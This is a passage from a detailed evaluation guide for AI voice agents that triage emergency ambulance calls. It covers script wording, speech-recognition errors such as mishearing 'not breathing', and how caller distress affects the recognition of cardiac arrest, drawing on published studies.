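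The researchers favoured stricter adherence to the protocol but advised against adding more trigger terms to it. Treating every unconscious patient as a cardiac arrest, whatever their breathing, would have raised sensitivity to 86.0% but lowered specificity to 93.4%. Adding a keyword or rule each time software misses an emergency can have unexpected effects, and in one AI tool extra rules made under-triage worse. After each change, the software's maker should repeat the whole test, including the cases the software used to handle correctly. The English results may not apply to every arrest, because the study left out patients who died at the scene.

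Other studies link compliance with better performance without showing causation. In *Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation for traumatic patients with out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, call-takers checked both consciousness and normal breathing in 59.4% of arrests with a medical cause and recognised 42.0% of them. When an injury caused the arrest, they checked both in 14.6% of cases and recognised 6.3%. The injury may have distracted them from the basic questions, but it may also have made the arrest harder to recognise in other ways. An evaluator should include callers who talk mainly about a wound or a crash, and check whether the agent still asks if the patient is awake and breathing normally.

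In the Norwegian study, centres sent ambulances more than two minutes later in the calls where call-takers followed the guideline least closely than in those where they followed it most closely. Part of the reason may be that call-takers followed the guideline more closely in the most urgent calls, for which centres would have sent ambulances faster anyway.

### How wording changes the answer

A language model can ask for the same information in many ways, and research on ambulance calls in Perth, Australia, suggests that even a small change in wording can affect the answer. The MPDS script there tells call-takers to say "okay, tell me exactly what happened". Riou, Whiteside and colleagues (2017), in *'Tell me what's happened'*, found that call-takers altered this line in 60% of cardiac arrest calls, often by saying "what's happened" instead of "what happened". With "what's happened", 72%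 of callers gave a short report of the problem, compared with 43% for "what happened". Others told a story, which took about 18 seconds, compared with about 9 for a report. Call-takers sent an ambulance about 8 seconds sooner after a report.

The same line can also confuse callers, depending on what they have already said. Riou, Ball and colleagues studied 200 cardiac arrest calls in *Hijacking the dispatch protocol* (2018). In 66 of them, the caller explained the problem before the call-taker asked, usually while the call-taker was trying to get an address. When the scripted line came later, these callers tended to hear it as a request for more detail. One woman had already said her husband had collapsed. When the call-taker asked what had happened, she described his asthma and upset stomach before saying she couldn't wake him.

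Information can also be lost entirely. Another caller said that her mother "can't breathe" while the call-taker was reading back the address. When the call-taker later asked what had happened, the caller described a collapse, odd noises and a seizure. She then said that her mother was finding it hard to breathe, and when the call-taker pressed her on whether her mother was breathing at all, she said yes. The call-taker did not recognise the arrest, and the patient died.

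In seven calls, the call-taker skipped the scripted line and repeated what the caller had already said, for example "so your husband's collapsed?" Callers usually confirmed it in a few words, and the call moved on. But IAED's audit standards class skipping the line as a "moderate deviation", and auditors could treat the replacement as a leading question, which the standards prohibit. Seven calls were too few for Riou and colleagues to recommend changing the script, but they show that auditors can penalise a call-taker for making good use of what the caller has already said.

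Wording seems to matter for instructions too. Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018), in *'We're going to do CPR'*, analysed 424 calls in which the call-taker had recognised a cardiac arrest. When call-takers asked whether callers wanted to do chest compressions, 43% agreed, compared with 84% for "we need to do CPR" and 97% for "we are going to do CPR". Call-takers may have chosen the softer question when a caller already sounded unwilling, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Even so, an agent that asks permission could lose time or get a refusal. Of the 66 callers who first declined, 25 agreed after the call-taker tried again.

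Paired cases with fixed answers cannot detect these effects, because a standardised caller gives the scripted answer however the agent phrases the question. To test wording, an evaluator needs people who answer in their own words. Volunteers could watch a video of someone collapsing and then talk to the agent, which would use one of two wordings chosen at random. The test would need about 45 volunteers per wording to detect a difference as large as 72% against 43%, and about 350 per wording to detect a ten-point difference. Volunteers are calmer than real callers, so the service should later check the results against live calls.

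The service should set the exact wording of the few questions that identify an immediate threat to life, and make the software use it every time. The language model can phrase less important questions freely, as long as the service logs what it says. A new version of the model may phrase things differently even if nobody has changed its instructions, so the service should compare new logs with earlier ones after every update.

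### Scripts, free questioning and unusual calls

The main argument for a strict script is that it keeps questioning consistent. IAED Journal's *Critical Decision Points* argues that scripted questions give call-takers the information they need when a wrong choice would send the wrong response. IAED has an interest in its own protocols, but the Dutch results support the argument, since a compulsory question about head injuries would have revealed the child's fall.

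Free questioning can work well when the person asking has enough training. Riou and colleagues cite a comparison of cardiac arrest calls in Richmond, United States, which used MPDS, and Oslo, which used criteria-based dispatch. Recognition of cardiac arrest did not differ significantly between the two. But nurses answer Norway's emergency calls, so their results are weak evidence that a language model could safely choose its own questions.

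Even call-takers who like their script sometimes have to depart from it. Those interviewed for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* described probing vague answers, and working out with the caller how to get a patient onto the floor when the scripted instructions didn't fit. They also said that people often misunderstood the scripted request to say "now" each time the patient took a breath. One suggested first telling the caller to watch the patient's chest or stomach rise and fall. If a maker copies a script into its software, the software will have the same kinds of problems.

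For most voice agents, the safest design is a short set of fixed questions followed by freer ones. The agent would always establish where the patient is, whether they are awake and whether they are breathing normally. If the caller has already given a clear answer, the agent could accept it but should confirm it, as the seven call-takers in Perth did. It could then follow up on whatever the caller says, as long as this doesn't delay an ambulance for a patient who clearly needs one.

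An evaluator should test this design with calls that don't fit the script:

- The caller is not with the patient. In one of the calls in the study by Kirby and colleagues, the caller seemed to say that a man was breathing, then admitted under further questioning that he was inside a pub and the caller was outside. The agent should accept "I don't know" and ask whether somebody nearby can check.
- There are two patients, such as a couple who both feel faint in a house with a faulty boiler. The agent should not drop the second patient because its form has room for only one.
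- The complaint matches no category. Most of the under-triaged cases in Vaud carried the label "undefined problem", so the agent should pass such calls to a person instead of choosing the nearest category or treating them as minor.

These calls can also be paired with milder versions. The couple with the boiler, for example, could be paired with two people who feel faint after giving blood. The evaluator can run every pair twice, once with the agent limited to its script and once with it free to ask follow-up questions. If the freer version recognises more of the unusual emergencies but sometimes fails to ask about breathing, the maker should add that question to the fixed core of questions and run the pairs again.

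## Testing speech recognition on distressed callers and poor lines

Makers of voice agents usually summarise the accuracy of their speech recognition in one figure, the word error rate, but a recogniser with a low rate can still reverse the most important fact in a call, such as whether the patient is breathing.

### One wrong word

To calculate the word error rate, somebody first writes down exactly what the speaker said. Software compares this reference transcript with the recogniser's version and counts the differences:

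Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript.

Suppose a woman says, "My husband fell in the kitchen and he's not breathing, please send an ambulance, we're at forty two Mill Road." That is 20 words. One recogniser transcribes "not" as "now" and gets everything else right, so its error rate is 5%. Another leaves out "my" and "please" and writes "a ambulance", so its error rate is 15%. The first has the lower error rate, but its transcript describes a man who is breathing. In a 500-word call, the same mistake would add only 0.2 percentage points to the rate.

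Speech recognition errors can be hard to spot in a transcript. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) used a version of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recogniser, to transcribe speech from 13 young British men with regional accents, recorded in a quiet room with good microphones. About 10% of the transcribed content was wrong. Of the errors that replaced one word or phrase with another, 88.5% changed the meaning, and 26.5% changed it while still making sense and sounding like the original. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

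### Counting critical errors

An evaluation should also report a critical-error rate. Clinicians listen to each test call and mark every fact the caller states that could change the response. The critical-error rate is the share of these facts that are missing or wrong in the transcript.

| Fact | Caller says | Transcript reads | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | "He's not breathing" | "He's now breathing" | Nobody starts chest compressions |
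| Consciousness | "She won't wake up" | "She woke up" | The call gets a lower priority |
| Address | "Fifteen Mill Road" | "Fifty Mill Road" | The crew goes to the wrong house |
| Age | "Eighteen months" | "Eighteen" | The agent uses adult questions for a toddler |
| Drug | "She's taken Xanax" | "She's taken Zantac" | A sedative overdose looks like a heartburn remedy |
| Negation | "He can't lift his arm" | "He can lift his arm" | A sign of stroke disappears |

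Suppose callers state 1,000 critical facts in 200 calls, and the recogniser gets 30 wrong. The critical-error rate is 3%, but if each error is in a different call, 15% of calls contain one. The evaluator should report both figures. Facts that the recogniser adds need a separate count, because they are not among the 1,000 that callers stated.

An existing "medical" error rate may not cover the words callers use. Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, counted errors in the names of diagnoses, procedures and drugs. They left out phrases such as "no pulse" and "short of breath" because they were interested in software that fills in ambulance reports. Callers are far more likely to use those phrases than to name a diagnosis.

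Speech recognition models are known to make mistakes with addresses. For *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. The 15 models tested got an average of 44% of the street names wrong. Together AI's summary of the same research, *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), gives the figure as 39%. The largest version of Whisper had a word error rate of 14% but got 27% of the street names wrong. Prompting the models with the information that an address would follow hardly helped. Even when the researchers supplied the full list of 29 names, average accuracy reached only 76%. An emergency service should therefore check the address against the phone's location data and read it back to the caller.

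Speech recognisers can miss short answers. Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023), in *Mm-hm, Uh-uh*, tested medical speech recognisers from Google and Amazon on 36 re-enacted doctor's appointments. The overall word error rates were 11.8% and 12.8%. But speakers used sounds such as "mm-hm" or "uh-uh" to convey a clinical fact 76 times, and the recognisers got 94.7% and 98.7% of these wrong. The 76 sounds made up only 0.06% of the words, so they had almost no effect on the overall rates. The recognisers usually dropped the answer or made it meaningless, and never turned a yes into a no, so an agent could catch many of these errors by asking again whenever it has no clear yes or no. The tests date from 2021, and newer software may do better.

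### What distress and poor lines do to speech

| Condition | What happens to the sound | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | The caller speaks faster and breaks off sentences | Words run together, or a false start reads as a statement |
| Shouting | Vowels drown out consonants, and the microphone may distort | "Can't" becomes "can" |
| Crying | Sobs interrupt words and change the voice | Words go missing, or a sob becomes a word |
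| Whispering | The voice loses its pitch and most of its volume | The software treats speech as silence |
| Overlapping voices | Two people's words reach the phone together | A bystander's "he's fine" looks like the caller's answer |
| Background noise | Quiet consonants disappear | The software picks a similar, more common word |
| Narrow telephone audio | A traditional line cuts off most sound above about 3,400 hertz, which helps to distinguish "s" from "f" | Letters change when the caller spells a name |
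| Dropped packets | Digital calls send sound in pieces, often 20 milliseconds long, and some never arrive | A short word such as "not" vanishes |

Phone software often fills the gap left by a dropped packet with a guess based on the sound before it. Losing eight packets in a row removes 160 milliseconds of speech, which can be enough to erase the word "not", and the result may still sound fairly smooth.

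Emergency callers also speak in short stretches, which give a recogniser fewer surrounding words to help identify an unclear one. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) describes a collection of French emergency calls in which the average stretch of caller speech lasted 1.7 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds in a collection made for research. *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (2023) adds that callers in the French collection had regional and foreign accents, and that alcohol, medication or a cold had altered some of their voices.

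Moser and colleagues added four kinds of background noise, at five volumes, to 99 synthetic German emergency dialogues and ran every version through six speech recognisers. Compared with the quietest condition, the word error rate was only about 2 percentage points higher when the speech was 8 decibels louder than the noise, 6 points higher when the speech was 3 decibels louder (about twice the power of the noise), and 20 points higher when the noise was 2 decibels louder than the speech. Sounds from a large crowded space, such as a train station, caused the most errors.

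One recogniser had been adapted to emergencies with less than two hours of German rescue dialogues. It performed worst, with a word error rate 52 points above the best system's, so buyers should not treat a label such as "trained on emergency speech" as a guarantee of accuracy. Moser and colleagues also used an automatic score for how closely each transcript matched the original meaning. Even in the loudest noise, it fell by only 0.04 on a scale that normally runs up to 1, but a score that compares whole dialogues can easily miss one reversed answer.

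Whispering and steady noise can make some words harder to recognize than others. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation software on English messages and found that every system got names wrong more often than other words. Much of the gap came from whispered messages and messages recorded with a fan running. The largest gap, 9.7 percentage points, added only about 0.2 points to that system's word error rate.

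Removing noise before transcription can make the transcript less accurate. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a word error rate of 32% on a short police body-camera recording with noise and overlapping voices. In early tests, speech clean-up software consistently increased the errors. An evaluator should therefore test the recogniser with the same phone system and noise filter that callers will use.

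### Text that nobody spoke

Some speech recognisers write words when no one is speaking. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, played 42 clips of quiet background noise to a large version of Whisper, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them. It also wrote words for 97% of music clips. Whisper predicts each word from the audio and the words it has already written. When the audio contains little information, the predictions come mainly from patterns in its training text.

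Text invented by a speech recogniser can look like a caller's answer. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites earlier research finding that such text often consists of repeated acknowledgements, fillers or phrases typical of subtitles. If an agent asks "Is he breathing?" and the caller goes quiet to check, an invented "yeah" could stop the agent from treating the call as a cardiac arrest.

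Real speech with long pauses also carries this risk. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study of more than 13,000 clips from a collection of recordings about aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Transcripts of speakers with longer pauses contained more invented text. Someone having a stroke might therefore be more likely than a bystander to get a false transcript.

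Training a recogniser to write nothing during silence can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, trained partly on audio without speech, wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of the phrases spoken in the test audio, compared with 69.8% for the earlier model. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips that contained repeated speech, which matters because a frightened caller may well say "he's not breathing" three times. Zolkepli got better results by training the software on both audio without speech and computer-generated recordings of the phrases it tended to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases.

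An evaluator should test for invented and deleted text together. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a simple method. The researchers took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. For an emergency line, an evaluator could add a barking dog, a television, an alarm or ten seconds of silence, then count any new words in the transcript as inventions and any missing words as deletions.

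Speech recognition should be tested separately on unclear speech. Harrington and colleagues found 69 stretches of speech that they could not reliably understand, and the software produced words for 57 of them. It left out the other 12 without marking a gap. In a triage call, the correct output is "unclear", followed by another question.

### Models that work directly from audio

A single model that takes in audio directly can misinterpret a call in ways that the transcript does not show. The transcript could read "not breathing" even though the model responded as if the patient were breathing. It might also respond to a voice on the television, or fill a gap in the audio with a plausible answer and continue.

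An evaluator can judge what a voice model understood from what it does next. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compared three kinds of phone agent, including GPT-Live. In one scripted line, the other party asked for 18,500. A reader who did not know which agent had replied classified each reply. An agent that named or offered 18,500 had understood the figure, while one that attributed 18,000 to the other party had not. Some replies mentioned no amount or made only a counter-offer, so the reader could not tell whether the agent had understood.

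In a medical call, an evaluator can tell that the agent understood if it replies "start pushing on his chest," but not if it replies "help is on the way." The agent should repeat critical facts aloud, for example "You said he is not breathing, is that right?", so that the caller can correct mistakes and the evaluator can score what the agent heard.

### InTriage and other emergency recordings

One of the few tests on real emergency calls comes from Singapore. *InTriage* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes software that transcribes calls in English, Chinese and Malay, extracts key facts, suggests questions and recommends a priority to a human call-taker. The paper reports a word error rate of 14.57% on about 40 hours of telephone recordings.

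That figure is the simple average of ten sets of recordings, only four of which came from the Singapore Civil Defence Force, which runs the emergency ambulance service. On those four, the software's error rate ranged from 10.6% to 15.3%. It did worst on calls to another public agency, where its error rate was 26.1% and two rival recognisers made fewer errors. The developers had trained it on 500 hours of the ambulance service's calls, so another service should not expect the same accuracy without similar training.

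InTriage scored 73.34% for extracting key information. This figure is labelled an F1 score in the paper's summary but average accuracy in the main text. An F1 score combines the share of extracted facts that are right with the share of stated facts that the software finds. The score for addresses was lower, at 62.63%. The researchers required an exact match, so some failures may have been harmless differences in spelling or format.

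He and colleagues also describe a call in which one misheard word changed the priority. Asked whether there was any blood after a crash, the caller said "oh, on my head", and the recogniser wrote "no". The software recorded that there was no bleeding and lowered the call from P2, an emergency, to P3, a minor one. In a second example, the call-taker asked if the patient had choked, and the caller's answer, "no, I am not sure", was transcribed correctly. The software recorded it as "no", though this did not change the priority. These calls may have been simulated, but an evaluator should trace errors in real calls in the same way.

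InTriage gave the right priority to 77% of P1 patients, who need the fastest response, compared with 65% for human call-takers. The two percentages appear to come from different numbers of patients (54 out of 70 would give 77%, and 32 out of 49 would give 65%), so the software and the call-takers may not have assessed the same calls. He and colleagues do not report how many wrong priorities resulted from a misheard word.

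Recordings from the scene of an emergency can be even harder to transcribe. *EgoEMS* (2025) tested four models on ten recordings of emergency crews. The best, Gemini 2.5, had a word error rate of 31%, even with instructions that described the medical setting and told it to filter out noise. By comparison, Harrington and colleagues put the best systems on a popular public leaderboard at about 4.4%. Buyers should not expect a system to match its leaderboard score on emergency calls.

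### Accents, languages and age

Speech recognition error rates can differ greatly between groups of speakers. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) cites research by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois, in which the untuned large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 89%. A medium-sized version that the researchers trained on Patois recordings reduced this to 30%, which still left nearly one word in three wrong.

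More training data would help, though slowly. TRIDENT also quotes a formula from the same research, in which the error rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of 0.269. Doubling the data would cut the rate by about 17%. Halving the rate, from 30% to 15%, would take about 13 times as much data, or more than 500 hours of Patois compared with the roughly 43 hours in Madden and colleagues' collection. The formula may not hold for that much data, and it describes ordinary speech rather than emergency calls.

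Accuracy also differs between speakers of the same widely spoken language. TRIDENT cites an earlier test of five commercial recognisers in which the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. In the street-name study, average accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for those with other primary languages. When Zhou and colleagues mapped the street names transcribed by a small version of Whisper, the average location error was 1.26 miles for the first group and 2.4 miles for the second, even after they excluded streets the map could not find and errors of more than 20 miles.

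Training can narrow the gap. Zhou and colleagues tuned models on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings of street names in varied accents, which improved results for speakers with other primary languages by nearly 60% relative to the untuned models. In Singapore, InTriage's error rates were 15.3% for calls that mixed English with Mandarin and 14.3% for calls that mixed English with Malay, close to the higher of its two rates for English emergency calls.

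The effect of age is much less clear. Zhou et al. found no significant effect, but they tested nobody under 20 and only four people aged 60 or over. He et al. do not break down their results by age or by how upset callers were. Services therefore need to run their own tests with children and older people. Children have higher voices and pronounce some words differently, while an older caller may speak softly or have slurred speech from an earlier stroke.

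### TRIDENT and unclear calls

No recogniser will understand everyone, so a service needs a plan for calls it cannot transcribe reliably. TRIDENT, a design for Caribbean emergency services, would involve a person sooner when the recogniser's confidence is low. It would decide only the order in which waiting callers reach a dispatcher, who would then do the triage.

A caller in the queue describes the emergency for 15 to 30 seconds. A version of Whisper adapted to Caribbean speech transcribes the description and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.7 counted as low. A language model scores how urgent the words are, and a third program checks the voice for signs of distress. If confidence is low and the voice sounds distressed, the call goes to the top of the queue and the system recommends that the dispatcher listen to the audio. The reasoning is that people under stress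 may shift from standard English towards Patois, so the recogniser is most likely to fail when the caller is distressed.

The design has a serious gap because a call with low confidence stays in the standard queue, with a note to check the audio quality, if the voice sounds calm and the transcript contains nothing urgent. A composed Patois speaker reporting a cardiac arrest could end up there, because the recogniser may have missed the urgent words. The paper also says that the system flags calls with confidence below 0.4 for immediate review, which conflicts with its own queue table. A safer rule would move every low-confidence call up the queue, however calm the caller sounds. The service would have to check how many calls that affects, since moving half of them up would not get the urgent ones answered sooner.

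The confidence score can also hide a single doubtful word, because it averages over the whole statement. Suppose the recogniser assigns a probability of 0.98 to 19 words and 0.3 to the twentieth, which is "not". TRIDENT's formula takes the geometric mean, which is about 0.92, well above the threshold. An agent should check its confidence in each critical fact separately and ask again about any that are doubtful. It should also ask again about facts that seem clear, because a recogniser can assign a high probability to a wrong word.

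Galbraith and colleagues have not tested TRIDENT on real Caribbean emergency calls or compared its queue order with dispatchers' judgement. They adapted the recogniser to radio-style broadcast speech because no collection of Caribbean emergency calls existed. They chose the thresholds from the literature and initial calibration, and did not test how other values would change the results. Processing takes 45 to 60 seconds on the small computer they propose, or about 12 seconds for the most distressed callers. The design therefore suits a hurricane, when people are already waiting, better than an ordinary day.

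### A test procedure

The evaluator should use the service's own recordings of real calls wherever the law allows, including calls that staff found hard to understand. If the recordings cannot leave the service's premises, the maker can install the software on site. Two people should transcribe each call without seeing the software's version, and clinicians should then mark the critical facts. Correcting the software's transcript instead saves time but can influence what people hear. Harrington and colleagues, who have extensive phonetic training, missed several errors when they first corrected transcripts this way.

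The evaluator then copies the clearer calls and changes one condition at a time, adding traffic or crowd noise at several volumes, converting the audio to narrowband telephone quality, or removing packets. Because the words stay the same, any extra errors come from the change. These copies cannot replace real noisy calls, since people raise their voices and repeat themselves when they struggle to hear. Actors can supply some of the missing speech, such as whispering, but their crying may differ from real crying.

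Evaluations should report the word error rate and the critical-error rate separately for children, older people, second-language speakers, each main accent, and calm and distressed callers. An average can also hide the worst calls. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) found that a recogniser for air traffic radio had an average word error rate of 26.8%, but that 9% of its transcripts had a rate above 60%. Each group needs enough different people, because results from 290 recordings of ten speakers are weak evidence of how well the system will recognise anyone else.

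**Trace each error to the disposition.** The evaluator gives the triage software the human transcript of a call, then the recogniser's transcript of the same call, and compares the dispositions. For 300 true emergencies, the results might look like this:

| | Recognised from the software's transcript | Missed from the software's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised from the human transcript | 267 | 18 |
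| Missed from the human transcript | 3 | 12 |

The system misses 15 emergencies (5%) with perfect transcripts and 30 (10%) with its own, so speech recognition doubles the miss rate. The maker should first study the 18 emergencies missed only with the system's own transcripts (top right). The 3 caught only with its own transcripts (bottom left) were caught by luck, through transcription errors, and should not count as evidence that the recogniser works. A language model may give different answers to the same text, so the evaluator should run each transcript several times before attributing a change to the recogniser.

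A model that works directly from audio has no transcript to replace. The evaluator can instead have someone re-record the caller's words clearly, then compare the model's decisions on the two recordings. The new recording also removes the distress from the voice, so a difference in decisions could come from the change in tone, from recognition errors on the original call, or from both.

Recorded callers also cannot answer new questions, so recordings can't show whether asking again or reading facts back corrects the errors. To test this, the evaluator needs people to ring the agent over real phone lines, including poor mobile connections. The test should count how many critical errors the agent corrects and how many seconds that takes. If the agent needs three attempts to establish that a man is not breathing, it should have passed the call to a person after the first one failed.

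## Testing how the system handles distressed, calm and reluctant callers

A voice agent can transcribe every word correctly and still fail a caller. It may move on to the next instruction while a woman is still screaming that she can't do the first, or accept without checking a calm nurse's statement that a patient is breathing. Evaluators can find these faults only by testing how the agent responds to callers' behaviour as well as their words.

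### The distress score

Many studies of callers' emotions use the Emotional Content and Cooperation Score, a scale from the US National Academy of Emergency Medical Dispatch. A rater listens to the call and chooses one of five levels. The answers in this table are invented.

| Level | Caller's state | Possible answer to "Is he breathing?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speaks normally | "No, I don't think so." |
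| 2 | Anxious but cooperative | "Hang on, let me look. No, he isn't." |
| 3 | Moderately upset but cooperative | "No! Oh God, what do I do?" |
| 4 | Uncooperative, not listening, yelling | "Stop asking questions and send someone!" |
| 5 | Uncontrollable, hysterical | Screaming, with no answer |

Few callers reach the top levels of distress. *Emotions in telephone calls to emergency medical services involving out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Ngo, Birnie and colleagues, 2022) describes an early study of 6,449 calls in which people reporting a cardiac arrest were much calmer than expected. Dispatchers in France scored 805 callers during the calls and put 92% at level 1 or 2, 2% at level 4 and nobody at level 5 (Ng Ping Cheung, Beringer and colleagues, 2026, *Emotional distress of callers requesting emergency medical communication center assistance*).

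The score has two weaknesses for testing. It combines emotion and cooperation, so it has no obvious place for a caller who calmly refuses to do chest compressions, or for one who sobs throughout but follows every instruction. Studies also apply it at different moments. The early study scored the start of each call, while a later one in Taiwan used the highest level the caller reached. An evaluator should rate emotion and cooperation separately at several points in the call to see whether the agent turns a level 2 caller into a level 4, which would mean it has done something wrong.

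### Distress, calm and recognition

Distress can make a cardiac arrest easier to recognise. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, reviewed 32 studies and found that callers were generally calm and cooperative. In the Taiwanese study, however, the recognition rate was highest for the most distressed callers (levels 4 and 5). A call-taker who hears a scream knows that something terrible has happened. The most distressed callers also started chest compressions sooner, after a median of 122 seconds compared with 170 for the rest.

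Only 31 callers were this distressed, however, and call-takers gave resuscitation instructions to just 54% of them, compared with 86% of the calmer callers. The rest of the distressed callers refused or were too distraught. A voice agent with the same results would score very well on recognition and speed, even though nearly half of its most distressed callers got no instructions.

Calm callers can falsely reassure the call-taker. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) analysed 21 calls in Copenhagen, including 13 in which the call-taker had not recognised the arrest. In one of these, a nursing home worker said a man was "fairly unconscious" and breathing "now and then". The call-taker sent the fastest response but ended the call without mentioning chest compressions. Call-takers tended to drop the cardiac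 arrest questions when the caller was a health professional, and the conversation became a relaxed chat between colleagues. Test callers should therefore include calm nurses and carers who use vague clinical language.

Another call shows how little time an agent may have with a frightened caller. The call-taker asked a woman whether her husband was breathing, and she said "Yes, I hope". When the call-taker asked about the colour of his face, she said she had to go and hung up. The ambulance came without lights and sirens.

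### What Danish call-takers did differently

Once the call-taker has recognised a cardiac arrest, good handling may largely make up for the caller's distress. In *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander’s emotional stress state*, Tuffley, Folke and colleagues (2023) studied 655 recognised cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen region. Raters judged 211 of the callers emotionally stressed. Of these, 62% were crying, 38% screaming and 49% not paying attention.

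Chest compressions began in 76.8% of calls with stressed callers and 73.9% of other calls. This difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with a rate from about 4 points lower to 10 points higher for stressed callers. The median time to the first compression was 164 seconds with stressed callers and 146 seconds with the others, but this difference was not significant either.

Call-takers recognised the arrest after a median of 73 seconds with stressed callers and 74 with the others, and began giving instructions after a median of 112 and 119 seconds. If the extra 18 seconds are real, stressed callers seem to have lost them between hearing the instructions and acting on them. However, recordings don't always show when compressions begin, and many calls had no recorded time.

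The call-takers also gave stressed callers continuing encouragement more often (in 62% of calls, compared with 54% for other callers) and more often explained how fast and how deep to press (65%, compared with 57%). They were more often assertive with stressed callers too ("we need to start CPR"), but that difference could have been due to chance. Their protocol doesn't tell them to encourage callers, so a developer who builds an agent from the protocol alone would leave encouragement out.

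Stressed callers reported more obstacles. A third said they could not move the patient, compared with a fifth of calmer callers, and 10% refused to do compressions, compared with 6%. The stressed callers were also more often alone, and most were relatives, while a third of the calmer callers were health professionals. Tuffley and colleagues included only recognised arrests, so their results cannot show whether distress causes call-takers to miss cardiac arrests.

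### When "yes" does not mean breathing

People often gasp for several minutes after their heart has stopped. This is called agonal breathing, and a caller who sees it may truthfully answer "yes" to "Is he breathing?" *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* examines how callers described breathing in 375 calls in Western Australia that call-takers had treated as cardiac arrests. Ambulance crews confirmed 320 of them. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 23 categories, including these:

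| Caller's description | Calls | Confirmed arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 92 | 90 (98%) |
| Not breathing | 265 | 230 (87%) |
| Blue or purple | 23 | 19 (83%) |
| Unsure | 56 | 43 (77%) |
| Yes, breathing | 32 | 22 (69%) |
| Gasping | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Laboured | 9 | 5 (56%) |

Some calls appear in more than one row. Of the 32 callers who said the patient was breathing, 15 also said at some point that the patient was not. An agent that records only the first or last answer could lose the contradiction. The agent should keep both answers and ask again. It should also never count "unsure" as a yes, since more than three quarters of the patients whose callers gave that answer were in cardiac arrest.

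The 69% comes from a study of 375 patients whom call-takers had already judged to be probably in cardiac arrest, often because of something else the caller had said, so it does not apply to every unconscious patient whose caller says yes. The study also leaves out the arrests that call-takers missed, where callers may have given the most misleading descriptions. A service building test cases from real wording should include its own missed arrests.

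The words callers use also depend on their language. Tamminen, Lydén and colleagues (2020) studied 80 Finnish calls in *Spontaneous trigger words associated with confirmed out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*. Callers used "korisee", which suggests a death rattle or choking sounds, in 17 of 51 true arrests and 5 of 29 false alarms. The paper translates it as "is wheezing", which could make an English reader think of asthma. Callers mentioned snoring once among the true arrests and six times among the false alarms, yet five of the six snoring patients in the Australian study were in cardiac arrest. These numbers are too small to justify rules for individual words, but they are a reason to have native speakers check any agent that translates a call before triaging it.

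Asking the caller to describe each breath may work better than repeating the yes-or-no question. The 2021 review by Kirby and colleagues cites studies in which recognition improved after call-takers began timing the breaths over ten seconds or asking callers to put a hand on the patient's belly. An evaluator can test this with a caller whose husband gasps once every eight seconds. The caller says yes when the agent asks if he is breathing, and reveals the long gaps only if the agent asks her to say when each breath comes.

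### Judging urgency from tone of voice

Software can also try to detect fear or distress in a caller's voice. Galbraith and colleagues, who designed TRIDENT for Caribbean emergency services, cite evidence that emotion recognition was 63% accurate on laboratory recordings but only 45.6% accurate on real emergency calls. They treat this drop as a reason to use vocal distress only to flag calls for human attention, not to classify them automatically.

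Those two figures, from the original comparison in *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, are only partly comparable. Each is the share of recordings that the software labelled correctly, averaged across four emotions, so guessing would score 25%. But the laboratory recordings came from ten English-speaking actors and included sadness and happiness, while the calls were in French and included fear and relief. When the researchers used only anger and neutral speech, which both collections contained, the scores were much closer, at 81.1% and 76.9%. Software trained on the actors and tested on the calls scored 61.9%, where guessing would score 50%. The change of language may explain some of that drop.

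Newer software does better on the same French calls. *Exploring Attention Mechanisms for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in an Emergency Call Center* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2023) reports about 75% from audio alone and 79.4% when the software also had transcripts typed by people. The software recognised fear about 70% of the time. The sample was easier than live calls, though, because it had equal numbers of clips for each emotion and the annotators had agreed on each clip's label.

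In the 2021 data, fewer than one caller clip in 20 was fearful. Suppose software analyses 1,000 clips, 50 of them fearful. If it recognises 70% of the fearful clips and mistakes 10% of the others for fear (a rate invented for this example), it will raise 35 correct alerts and 95 false ones.

Even perfect emotion recognition would be a poor way to find emergencies. Chin, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) built software to detect callers at levels 4 and 5 in 337 cardiac arrest calls. According to Ngo and colleagues, it detected 39% of those callers, with a specificity of 98%. But only 25 of the 337 callers were at those levels, so a flawless version would have flagged 7% of the arrests.

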